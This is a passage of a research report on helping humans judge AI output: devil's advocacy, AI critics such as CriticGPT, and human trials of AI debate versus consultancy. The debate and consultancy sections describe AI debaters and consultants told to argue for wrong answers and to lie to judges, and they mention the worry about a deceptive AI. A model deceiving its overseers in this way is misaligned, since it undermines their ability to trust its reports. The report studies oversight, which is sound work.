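| Cosier and Aplin | Alone | Devil's advocacy |
| *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* | Alone | Devil's advocacy on strategic alternatives (in writing) and independence from the expert |
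| Chanin and Shapiro | In teams | Dialectical inquiry on some measures, but not consistently |
| Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan | In groups | Dialectical inquiry on assumptions |
| Schweiger and colleagues | In groups | Neither |
| *The Boundaries Extended* | In teams | Dialectical inquiry |
| Valacich and Schwenk | In groups | Devil's advocacy |

None of the experiments with lone readers favours dialectical inquiry, while three of the five with groups favour it at least in part. This fits the conclusion of Fjermestad's review that the effects depend on whether participation is active or passive. But eight experiments are too few to establish a pattern, especially when they measure outcomes as different as profit, predictions and the quality of assumptions.

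Counting wins also ignores the size of each effect and of each study. In a meta-analysis, the analyst accounts for both by converting every result to a common scale, often the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, and giving larger studies more weight. Suppose ten experiments each compare eight people with eight others, and the true difference is half a standard deviation. Most will find no significant difference, so a reviewer who counts wins might conclude that the methods are equally good. Pooling the ten gives a comparison of 80 people with 80, which would detect the difference nearly 90% of the time.

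In *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, Schwenk (1989) pooled a collection of these studies to settle a dispute over them, and the change of technique led to different conclusions from those of an earlier review. Schwenk published a further meta-analysis in 1990. Pooling cannot correct a fault that the studies share. If most of them gave people a counterplan to read and left out the debate, the average measures how well reading a counterplan works, and Mitroff and Mason's complaint about single experiments applies to it too.

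#### Why companies and laboratories disagree

The split Fjermestad found between field studies and experiments is less of a conflict than it seems. The field studies, like Mason's at RMK, generally had no comparison group that used a devil's advocate. The experiments make that comparison, but usually with people and problems that offer less material for a counterplan.

Most participants in the experiments were students, whereas the field studies involved practising managers. A manager can compare a counterplan with years of experience of the company's customers and staff. A student who knows only what is on the case sheet has little basis for deciding between two plausible plans, and may find a specific criticism of one plan easier to use.

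Fjermestad also notes that managers and leaders are clearly involved in the field studies but absent from the experiments. A chief executive can insist that both sides get a proper hearing, ask for missing information and make sure the debate has some effect. In a laboratory group of equals, members who dislike the counterplan can ignore it.

A person judging an AI's work may resemble the manager in some cases and the student in others. An experienced programmer comparing two programs can run them, question the AIs that wrote them and recognise familiar mistakes. Someone with no coding experience has to rely on what the AIs say about the programs. The experiments suggest that a rival answer would be more useful to the programmer, although no management study tested this directly.

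Evidence from neighbouring fields supports devil's advocacy more than most other techniques, but the studies seldom compare it with a counterplan. In a dissertation on intelligence work, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Coulthart evaluated 12 techniques for structuring an analyst's judgement. A systematic review based on a random sample of more than 2,000 studies found moderate to strong evidence for three of them, including devil's advocacy. It also found that conflict tends to improve the quality of analysis.

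Intelligence analysts, like people who oversee AI, often have to judge claims they cannot check directly. One in three of the analysts Coulthart surveyed at a US intelligence agency said they never used such techniques. Training and a belief in the techniques' value were associated with using them, while time pressure was not. Reviewers who consider a challenger a waste of time won't benefit from it, even if it works well in an experiment.

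Collins is more cautious in the course text *Improving deliberation*, calling the research on devil's advocates mixed and their usefulness heavily dependent on context. Collins also notes that few studies have examined them in organisations outside the laboratory.

### Sincere and assigned dissent

A devil's advocate may not believe the criticism they make, which could weaken its effect. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone had been told to argue as a devil's advocate. They tested three versions of the assigned role, in which the other members knew that the person held the assigned view, knew that the person held a different view, or didn't know what the person thought.

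The researchers measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people came up with. Sincere dissent beat all three versions of the devil's advocate role. Even a devil's advocate known to agree with the assigned position was less effective than someone who had taken that position without being asked. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate had seemed to make people think of more reasons to support their original view, although the role was meant to make them question it.

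Charlan Nemeth offered an explanation in an interview with Ilaria Schlitz, reported in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. Nemeth believes that people rethink an issue because they have met someone who truly disagrees, rather than because of the information that person provides, and that they cannot have a real argument with someone who is pretending. Nemeth also thinks a sincere dissenter can free others to think for themselves even when the dissenter is wrong.

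If this carried over completely to AI critics, it would be bad news for them, because a developer can tell a model to object but cannot tell it to be sincere. It is hard to say whether a language model believes anything, but a developer can use its behaviour to draw a similar distinction between sincere and role-played objections. A model's criticism of a program agrees with its own verdict if it usually calls the program faulty when someone neutrally asks for an assessment. If it usually approves the program and objects only on instruction, it is playing a role. In assigned-side debate, one of the two debaters will often be playing a role in this sense. In a proposer-critic debate, the critic may instead agree with the proposer.

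The mere fact that a critic objects is evidence of an error only if the critic was free to approve the answer. Suppose such a critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If 30 answers in 100 are wrong, it will object to 24 of those and to 14 of the 70 right ones. An objection then raises the chance that an answer is wrong from 30% to 24 in 38, or about 63%, before the judge has even read it. This works whether or not the critic has beliefs, as long as it objects more often to wrong answers than to right ones.

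The psychological effect that Nemeth describes is harder to transfer to AI critics. It seems to depend on people recognising another person's conviction, and they may not believe an AI has any. Nemeth and colleagues also counted the solutions people devised, while someone judging an AI's work mostly has to decide whether an existing solution is right. An experimenter could test whether beliefs about the critic matter by showing all judges the same critiques, but telling some that the critic was ordered to object and others that it was free to approve. Because the arguments would be identical, any difference in verdicts would come from what the judges believed about the critic.

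Nemeth thinks one exercise comes close to sincere dissent. At the investment firm Finchwood Capital, people who have already decided to buy a stock must spend several days writing a detailed case against the purchase, then answer questions about it. Taking seriously the idea that they are wrong stimulates their thinking. An AI could write such a memo in a minute, but the decision-makers would then skip the work that was supposed to change their minds.

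A critic's sincerity also matters less when the judge can check the criticism. The input "3 3" breaks the tree program whether the critic who found it was sincere, following orders or guessing. But if a critic says only that the program's general approach is unsound, a judge who can't assess that claim has to consider why the critic made it.

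## How written critiques help people find errors in AI output

A critic's claims are easier to check when each one points to a particular place in the answer. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in ChatGPT's code, reads a task and an answer, then quotes each suspect passage and comments on it (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

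One example asks for a function that opens files only if they are inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's program checks whether the file's full path starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT quotes that line and warns that users could get around the check with a similarly named directory or a symlink (a file that redirects to another location).

The judge can test this one claim instead of searching the whole program. The path "/safedir2/passwords.txt" also starts with "/safedir", so the program would open a file it should refuse. Confirming this takes a minute and very little knowledge of security.

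The same critique also includes a complaint that the program opens files only for reading, although the task required nothing else. The judge has to consider this complaint too, even though it doesn't help them evaluate the program.

### Flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested whether critiques help people find errors in summaries of one aspect of a text. In one example, a summary of a story's setting describes a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the summary should have mentioned that the setting is a video game.

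The researchers asked paid reviewers to list as many flaws as they could in each summary. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click. The model wrote some of the summaries. People wrote the others, some honestly and some with a deliberately hidden flaw.

Reviewers who saw the critiques listed about 50% more flaws than those working alone and took hardly any longer. They found something to criticise in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for the other group. But they may have been accepting whatever the critic suggested, since they edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted.

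The writers of the deliberately flawed summaries had recorded the flaw they hid in each one, so they could tell whether a reviewer had found it. Reviewers found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without. The writers also judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid, close to the 73% for unassisted reviewers. But because assisted reviewers made more criticisms in total, these figures imply that invalid criticisms rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

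The biggest increases were in minor flaws and omissions, although reviewers also found more of the serious flaws. Since their task was to list flaws, the experiment doesn't show how often a critique would have changed a decision to accept or reject.

Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. Reviewers found flaws in over 85% of the weakest models' summaries, but in under 70% of the best models'. Even among summaries in which a person had found a flaw, critics had more trouble with those by larger models, so the difference may not be due only to better summaries. Larger models were also better critics, and their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster than the summaries became harder to criticise. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to assume that this would always hold.

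The models could also often detect that a summary was flawed without producing a critique that explained why, and this gap did not clearly shrink as models grew. A critique that identifies no flaws is therefore weak evidence that an answer is sound.

### Training a critic on planted bugs

Saunders and colleagues trained their critic to imitate critiques written by people. McAleese and colleagues instead trained CriticGPT on people's ratings of critiques. Raters may not be able to tell whether a critique has missed something, so the team had bugs inserted into the code, which let raters check whether a critique found them.

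Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. They knew where the bug was, so they could easily see which critiques had found it. The researchers trained CriticGPT to write the kind of critique that the contractors ranked highly.

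For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience wrote their own critiques. They typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer and could run the code, but CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs. The researchers also tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT's own mistakes that an earlier rater had noticed. For these mistakes, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

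Other contractors edited critiques written by CriticGPT. They often deleted comments and less often added them. The edited critiques were more thorough than those written by people working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those of unaided people. The editors therefore helped mainly by removing bad criticisms. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that trainers sometimes label answers wrongly after seeing an invented problem.

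In another test, CriticGPT examined ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person read the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the second person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. The difference overstates how much a critique helps its reader, because CriticGPT also selected which answers were reviewed again. In the other 76% of cases, the second person reviewed an objection that did not substantially lower the rating.

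McAleese and colleagues got worse results when they measured verdicts directly. They showed contractors two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem, one correct and one faulty, with critiques of both. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. The critiques did not significantly help them. The researchers suspect the critic was at a disadvantage, because they had generated many solutions to find suitable pairs but used only one critique per solution. The tree program was also a contest solution with a subtle fault, so this result may be a better guide to such cases than the results on everyday code.

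### The cost of false alarms

A critic that lists more problems will usually catch more real bugs, but it will also raise more false alarms. Whether the longer list is worth having depends on how long each claim takes to check. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that reviewers in industry took about 10 minutes to check a warning from an automatic bug-finding tool, but about 3 minutes if an AI had explained it.

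Suppose 100 programs contain 30 serious bugs. A cautious critic finds 15 of them and makes 10 false claims. An eager critic finds 24 and makes 120 false claims. A reviewer has eight hours to check the claims, takes them in random order and judges each one correctly.

| | Cautious critic | Eager critic |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to check | 25 | 144 |
| Time to check them all at 10 minutes each | 4 hours 10 minutes | 24 hours |
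| Bugs confirmed in eight hours at 10 minutes each | 15 | About 8 |
| Time to check them all at 3 minutes each | 1 hour 15 minutes | 7 hours 12 minutes |
| Bugs confirmed in eight hours at 3 minutes each | 15 | 24 |

At 10 minutes per claim, the eager critic finds more bugs but the reviewer confirms fewer, because the reviewer has time to check only a third of the list. At 3 minutes per claim, the eager critic is clearly better. So making claims easier to check can help as much as making the critic more accurate. But 3 minutes must be enough for a real check, because a reviewer who saves time by trusting the explanation will accept false claims along with true ones.

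Developers can adjust how readily an AI critic reports problems. McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest score, which combined its predicted rating with an adjustable bonus for each passage it quoted. A bigger bonus led to longer critiques that identified more real bugs but also reported more that didn't exist. The researchers didn't know which setting would be best for people rating answers. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) describes the same trade-off with teams of AI reviewers. Adding reviewers caught more of the key bugs but raised more false alarms, and a further AI step that filtered out doubtful comments could also remove comments about real bugs.

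Current models still show this trade-off. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) compares eight models as reviewers of AI-written scientific code. They caught between 31 and 46 of 47 planted defects and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 sound changes. The developers chose GPT-5.6 Sol, which caught the most defects, even though it also rejected the most sound changes.

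If 30 of 100 answers are wrong, a critic with GPT-5.6 Sol's rates would flag about 29 of the wrong answers and 41 of the right ones. A flagged answer would have about a 42% chance of being wrong, only modestly above the original 30%. The critic's approval would be much more informative, since only about one of the 30 answers it approved would be wrong. A judge could therefore spend nearly all the available time on the flagged answers.

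### Whether the critic found the real error

These rates can overstate a critic's accuracy, because a critic may reject a faulty answer for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues built the FindTheFlaws datasets to detect such cases. They collected worked solutions in subjects including medicine, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language, and had experts mark the errors. A critic has to say whether each solution is flawed and, if so, what the flaw is.

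A model that can tell sound solutions from flawed ones may still fail to name the error. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as two other leading models of early 2025 at the first task but much worse at the second. A correct verdict can also rest on bad reasoning. GPT-4 wrote explanations that correctly classed 648 programs as working or broken, in some cases after a prompt had implied the verdict. Experts found problems in 323 of those explanations.

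The scores for naming errors are rough, partly because another AI model decided whether a critic's description matched the expert's. Experts also disagree with each other. On hard medical questions, a clinician who took the same test as the models named the reference error in only 34% of the flawed answers.

Newer critics do well on the second task when the errors are clear-cut. In the astrophysics comparison, the eight models made 308 correct rejections and named the planted defect in 295 of them. This accuracy helps a human judge, who can confirm a specific defect but would waste time looking for one that isn't there.

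### Newer trials with people

Reviewers in the two OpenAI studies found more flaws with an AI critic's help, but a later trial with professional programmers did not replicate this result. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted issues in short programs and had 29 developers write 72 reviews of them. A third of the reviews were written from scratch, a third started from a review by GPT-4, and the rest started from a review that listed every planted issue, which the researchers passed off as AI-written.

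The developers found a median of 50% of the planted issues whether they worked alone or with GPT-4's review. The review already listed 42% of the issues on average, so developers who had it added little. They kept 89% of the issues it raised and mostly looked at the places it flagged. Together, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers working alone. The assisted reviews contained more issues in total, but the extra ones were of low severity.

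The critique therefore seems to have replaced the developers' own search. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing it only after reviewers have written their comments, but developers may not like that. In a trial at a Swedish company, described in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers generally preferred AI-led reviews to asking the AI for help on demand, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

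Developers given the perfect review reported nearly all of its issues, so they found far more than the other groups, but they saved no time because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Today's critics come closer to the perfect review than GPT-4 did, although they still raise false alarms and that review had none. Better critics may therefore improve reviews without making them quicker. Consistent with this, the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of code.

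In fact-checking, the benefit depended on which parts of the AI's work people saw. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built an AI that searched the web, collected quotations, reasoned about each claim in a sentence and gave a verdict. They tested people on the 280 sentences the AI was least sure about. People working alone were right 69.3% of the time. Seeing the search results and quotations raised this significantly, to 73.3%, but adding the AI's reasoning and verdict removed the overall gain.

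People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% accuracy when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than the 61.5% that people reached without help. Showing people only quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

Developers could design code critics on the same principle, to supply a failing input such as "3 3" rather than just a verdict. But even evidence may help only beginners, because the quotations no longer made a significant difference once the raters had more practice. At that point, showing raters the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate.

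Help with checking can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had people research GPT-4's answers online. One group also received GPT-4's advice on how to check its claims. The advice did not help overall, and both groups grew more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. A model that gave a wrong answer may also give advice that steers people away from the evidence against it, which is a reason to use a different model as the critic.

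People also have trouble noticing an AI assessor's mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's grading of teaching videos after researchers planted errors in it. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and disputed 10% of the correct gradings. Judging teaching is more subjective than judging whether a program works, so people may do better at checking a critique of code. But the result suggests that human reviewers may not reliably filter out problems a critic invents.

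The main change since the two OpenAI papers is that AI critics now sometimes find technical flaws that specialists overlook. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals and credited them with valid points that the human reviewers had missed. One scientist thought the AI reviews were very good on technical matters, but said the human reviewers made points that come only from years of experience. The trials with people are less encouraging, because they show that improving the critic does not automatically improve people's judgments.

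### What a critique leaves out

A critic cannot quote missing text the way it can quote a faulty line. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, and together they caught 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions, made by deleting information from the papers. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the pooled reviews may have required a great deal of checking.

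Saunders and colleagues' critic, by contrast, was particularly useful for finding omissions. This may be because it could compare the summary with the original text. Someone reading a paper that leaves out a detail has no complete version to compare it with, and has to know what such papers should report.

Critics need to know the relevant standard in other cases too. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a small experiment with bugs that broke a professional convention, such as dividing an insurance premium by a fixed 365 days where the convention requires the actual number of days. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on whether the code revealed the convention. The AI reviewer compared the code with its written description, so it could miss an error that the description didn't rule out. A rival program by someone who knew the convention would give a different premium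 in a leap year, which would at least alert the judge to a possible error.

Some errors also have no single location. OpenAI notes that CriticGPT's training focused on mistakes a critic can point to in one place, while real mistakes may be spread across an answer. A plan can contain 20 reasonable steps and still be a poor way to reach its goal. The critic may find nothing in it to quote, but a much better plan would make the weakness obvious.

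A critique can suggest a repair, but fixing one fault may not produce a working answer, as with the tree program. For the file program, CriticGPT recommended a function that compares whole directory names. This would block "/safedir2/passwords.txt", but the function does not follow symlinks, which CriticGPT had mentioned in the same comment, so a symlink inside "/safedir" could still lead to a file outside it.

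## How people judge between competing AI answers

A judge who sees a better answer can notice a weakness in the first one that a critic would miss. In a debate, the judge sees two answers, and an AI argues for each.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game for two AIs and a human judge. Both AIs see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. Only one AI can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

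"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AIs advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of the passport or known about the faster service, but can weigh each point once it is raised. The debate follows one line of argument and skips everything else, such as Bali's beaches, because the losing side should have chosen a different line if it would have been more convincing.

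The method assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Whether this holds in practice has to be tested, but Irving and colleagues show why it is true for some mathematical problems. Suppose Alice says that there are 169 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are really 168. To spare the judge from testing 1,000 numbers, the rules make Alice say how many of the primes are in each half of the range. The two figures have to add up to 169, so at least one is false. Bob picks a half with a false figure, and Alice must split that half again. After at most ten splits, Alice is defending a false claim about a single number, perhaps that 901 is prime, and Bob wins by pointing out that 901 is 17 × 53. The judge only has to do some addition and check one multiplication.

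Each time the range doubles, the debate needs only one more split. Irving and colleagues describe this using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge limited to fast computations can check any answer that comes with a short proof, which covers the problems in the class NP. By judging a debate between perfect players, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which includes all of NP and problems such as perfect play in any competitive game of limited length.

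Few everyday questions split this neatly, and real debaters are not perfect. A dishonest debater may also make an argument so tangled that the honest one can't find the false step.

One experiment in the same paper bears on whether a challenger should have to supply an answer. Two programs had access to a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels of it to an image classifier, which received only those pixels. One program, the honest one, argued for the right digit, and its opponent tried to make the classifier get it wrong. The honest program won 74.4% of the six-pixel games when its opponent could win with any wrong digit. It won 88.9% when the opponent had to commit to one wrong digit at the start, even though an image counted as a loss for the honest program if any of the nine possible wrong digits succeeded.

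A liar who has claimed that an image shows an 8 can't switch to a 3 when the pixels start to favour it. By analogy, a critic who only has to raise doubts may have more room to mislead than a challenger who must defend one alternative. But the judge in this experiment was a small neural network, and people may react differently.

### Picking a winner or writing a new plan

Debate resembles Mason's dialectical inquiry in that the decision-maker hears advocates of two complete answers, in the hope that each will bring up what the other would rather leave out. But Mason's managers then wrote their own plan, whereas the judge of a debate has to pick a winner. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through the holiday debate, she should lose because she has in effect admitted that Alaska is worse than Bali, even though Hawaii might have been the most useful suggestion in a planning meeting.

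Dialectical inquiry and AI debate also produce the rival answer differently. In dialectical inquiry, someone builds a counterplan by reversing the plan's assumptions. In the original debate proposal, each AI chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Experimenters usually assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one instead. Irving and colleagues suggested this for experiments because, if the honest side beats every liar, an AI that has learned to debate well should be honest.

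### Three years of reading tests

Early tests used human writers in place of AIs. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired people to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each argument came with up to three quotations. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds with the story, too little time to read it. They did better with the quotations than with the story alone, but adding the arguments didn't help them further. A quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

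The writers had argued for their answers without replying to each other, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in the wrong argument. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of rebuttals, gave judges up to five minutes for each verdict and let them decline to answer. Judges who read the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% for those who saw only the story and the quotations. The arguments made no statistically significant difference, and when the researchers rewarded judges more for declining if unsure, the error rates were almost the same.

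These judges could search the story themselves, but those in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) could not see it. Nineteen people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judges saw only the arguments and short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. They could question the debaters and decide when to end the debate. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single person argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

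Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. Consultants quoted more of the story per round than the two debaters did together. Michael and colleagues suggest that a debater's claim becomes more believable when an opponent who has read the story doesn't dispute it, while a consultant has to back up every claim. A critic who had read the story could provide the same check without arguing for another answer. The experiment supports having an opponent, but it doesn't show that the opponent needs to defend a rival answer.

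The judges made about 25 mistakes in each condition. The researchers also tagged the causes of these mistakes, and a mistake could have several.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | Not applicable |
| Honest side did not use important evidence | 20% | 46% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
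| Dishonest side played to the judge's false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |

Michael and colleagues find this encouraging for debate. They argue that judges can learn to wait for a reply before deciding, and that better debaters would make better use of the evidence, while better consultants would hide it more skilfully. But better debaters would presumably also lie more skilfully. When GPT-4 argued, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so having an opponent brought no detectable benefit. GPT-4 often reused quotations and engaged poorly with the other side's arguments.

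In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results with AI debaters. For each turn, they had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 arguments and used the one that a model rated most persuasive. The judges again could not see the story, but a tool confirmed which quotations were real. People were right 60% of the time with only the question and the two answers, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. In earlier work, people with the full text had scored 89% on a slightly harder set of questions, so the debates brought judges most of the way to the accuracy they could have reached by reading the story.

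Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. The judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. When they read finished debates, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. As in the earlier study, mistakes most often came from weak arguments on the honest side, usually because the debater had chosen poor quotations.

### Changing people's minds

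The judges in these experiments had no prior opinion about the stories. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, instead chose questions that many people would initially get wrong. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about developments in science and technology. One pair sets the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s against the claim that it paid for research into such flights and gave up because they were not viable.

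Each participant picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The study analyses 507 human decisions across five versions of the experiment, but its main result comes from the 92 people who judged a debate alone and then answered the same question again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain.

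The percentages imply that 19 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way. So 35% of those who started out wrong changed their minds, compared with 11% of those who started out right. If the debates had only made people less sure of their first choice, right or wrong, the two rates would have been about equal.

Still, 57.6% is only 7.6 points above the 50% expected from guessing. Two more groups read the same kind of debate and gave a verdict before discussing it with others. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, but neither rise was significant. Across all three groups, which included 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain is smaller than the one Carro and colleagues emphasise, but the estimate is more reliable because it draws on more than three times as many people.

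Consultancy did not help. Among the 80 people who questioned a single AI, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. More people changed their minds after consultancy (34 of 80) than after debate (23 of 92), but slightly more of those 34 switched to the wrong answer than to the right one. This is roughly what one would expect if people tended to believe whatever the consultant said, since the researchers had it argue for both true and false statements.

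Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. After the debate about the 1970s ban, for example, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on their first question. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% in the main version. But that score was not significantly above chance (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests), and the margin of error on the comparison with the main version runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better. The result therefore leaves open whether debates teach people anything beyond the question being debated.

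Combining several people's verdicts seemed to help more. The researchers sorted participants who had read the same debate into groups of three and took a majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Groups that discussed the debate did not become more accurate, scoring 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

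The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models had probably learned most of these facts in training, so they had less to learn from a debate than people did. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people are better at judging debates.

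People also did far worse here than the 88% that Khan and colleagues reported. Verified quotations may explain much of the gap, since the debaters here had no source text to quote from. The researchers had also told participants not to look anything up. In the debate about supersonic flight, one AI pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, and the other denied that anyone had built a reliable supersonic airliner. Participants who had never heard of Concorde had to decide which AI to believe without being able to check.

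### A right answer and a hidden text

Across the human experiments, the clearest gains came when judges could not read the source.

| Experiment | Who debated | Could judges read the source? | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in comparison conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, with rebuttals | People | Yes, for up to five minutes | 72% | 75% with story and quotations |
| Michael and colleagues | People | No | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
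| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | No | 78% | 80% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | No | 88% | 78% with consultancy, 60% unaided |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | There was no source text | 58% | 49% with consultancy, 41% before the debate |

In all of these experiments, one of the two answers was also guaranteed to be right, so a judge who found a fatal flaw in one could accept the other without understanding it. This may explain an odd result from Michael and colleagues. When GPT-4 acted as a consultant, judges were right 74% of the time if it defended the right answer and 87% if it defended the wrong one. GPT-4 was bad at lying, and a judge who caught it lying could infer that the other answer was right, although nobody had argued for it.

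Unless an experiment guarantees that one answer is right, someone comparing two AI-written programs can't conclude that one is right because the other is faulty. If each AI is wrong 30% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the second program still has a 30% chance of being wrong after the first is proven faulty. That chance is higher if the two AIs tend to make the same mistakes. Other researchers have tested debates in which both answers may be wrong, but the human trials in this report don't include that case.

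Hiding the text also helps debate by making any real quotation informative. The unaided judges in the 2024 study did not do much better than guessing because they knew nothing about the story. In the single-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues found that quotations improved accuracy but arguments didn't. Part of the rise from 60% to 88% must then come simply from seeing pieces of the story. A person checking a program, by contrast, usually has all of the code already but lacks the skill to judge it.

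In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on nine sets of questions. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than when answering without the article. Giving the judge the article worked even better. On questions in subjects such as mathematics and logic, where judges and debaters had the same material, debate brought little or no benefit. GPT-3.5 improved, Gemini Pro 1.0 did not improve significantly, and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse than when it answered alone. Gemini Pro 1.5 was also the debater, so it had no stronger model to learn from.

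These models are old and were trained to answer questions rather than to judge arguments, which may have put debate at a disadvantage. The 2026 results suggest that people can gain from a debate even when nobody hides a text from them. However, the AI debaters probably knew many facts that the participants did not, so the debates could still supply missing information. It is harder to say whether a debate helps someone who has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning, as is usually the case for a person reviewing code.

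### The consultant who has to be wrong

Debate also looks good next to consultancy because the experimenter makes the consultant defend a wrong answer half of the time. Let p be the share of cases in which the consultant is right, a the judge's accuracy in those cases, and b the judge's accuracy when the consultant is wrong. The judge's overall accuracy is pa + (1 − p)b.

In the 2023 experiment, dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time, so b was 60%. With p at one half, an overall accuracy of 74% implies that a was about 88%. If the consultant could choose its answer and was right 90% of the time, and judges stayed equally sceptical, their accuracy would be 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 85%. That is close to the 84% they achieved with debate, and it requires only one expert. In practice, judges would probably trust a more reliable consultant more, which would raise a and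 lower b.

Michael and colleagues chose this baseline to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, in which an AI has learned to argue for wrong answers as well as for right ones. The comparison is reasonable for someone worried about a deceptive AI, but it exaggerates the benefit of adding an opponent to an assistant that is usually right.

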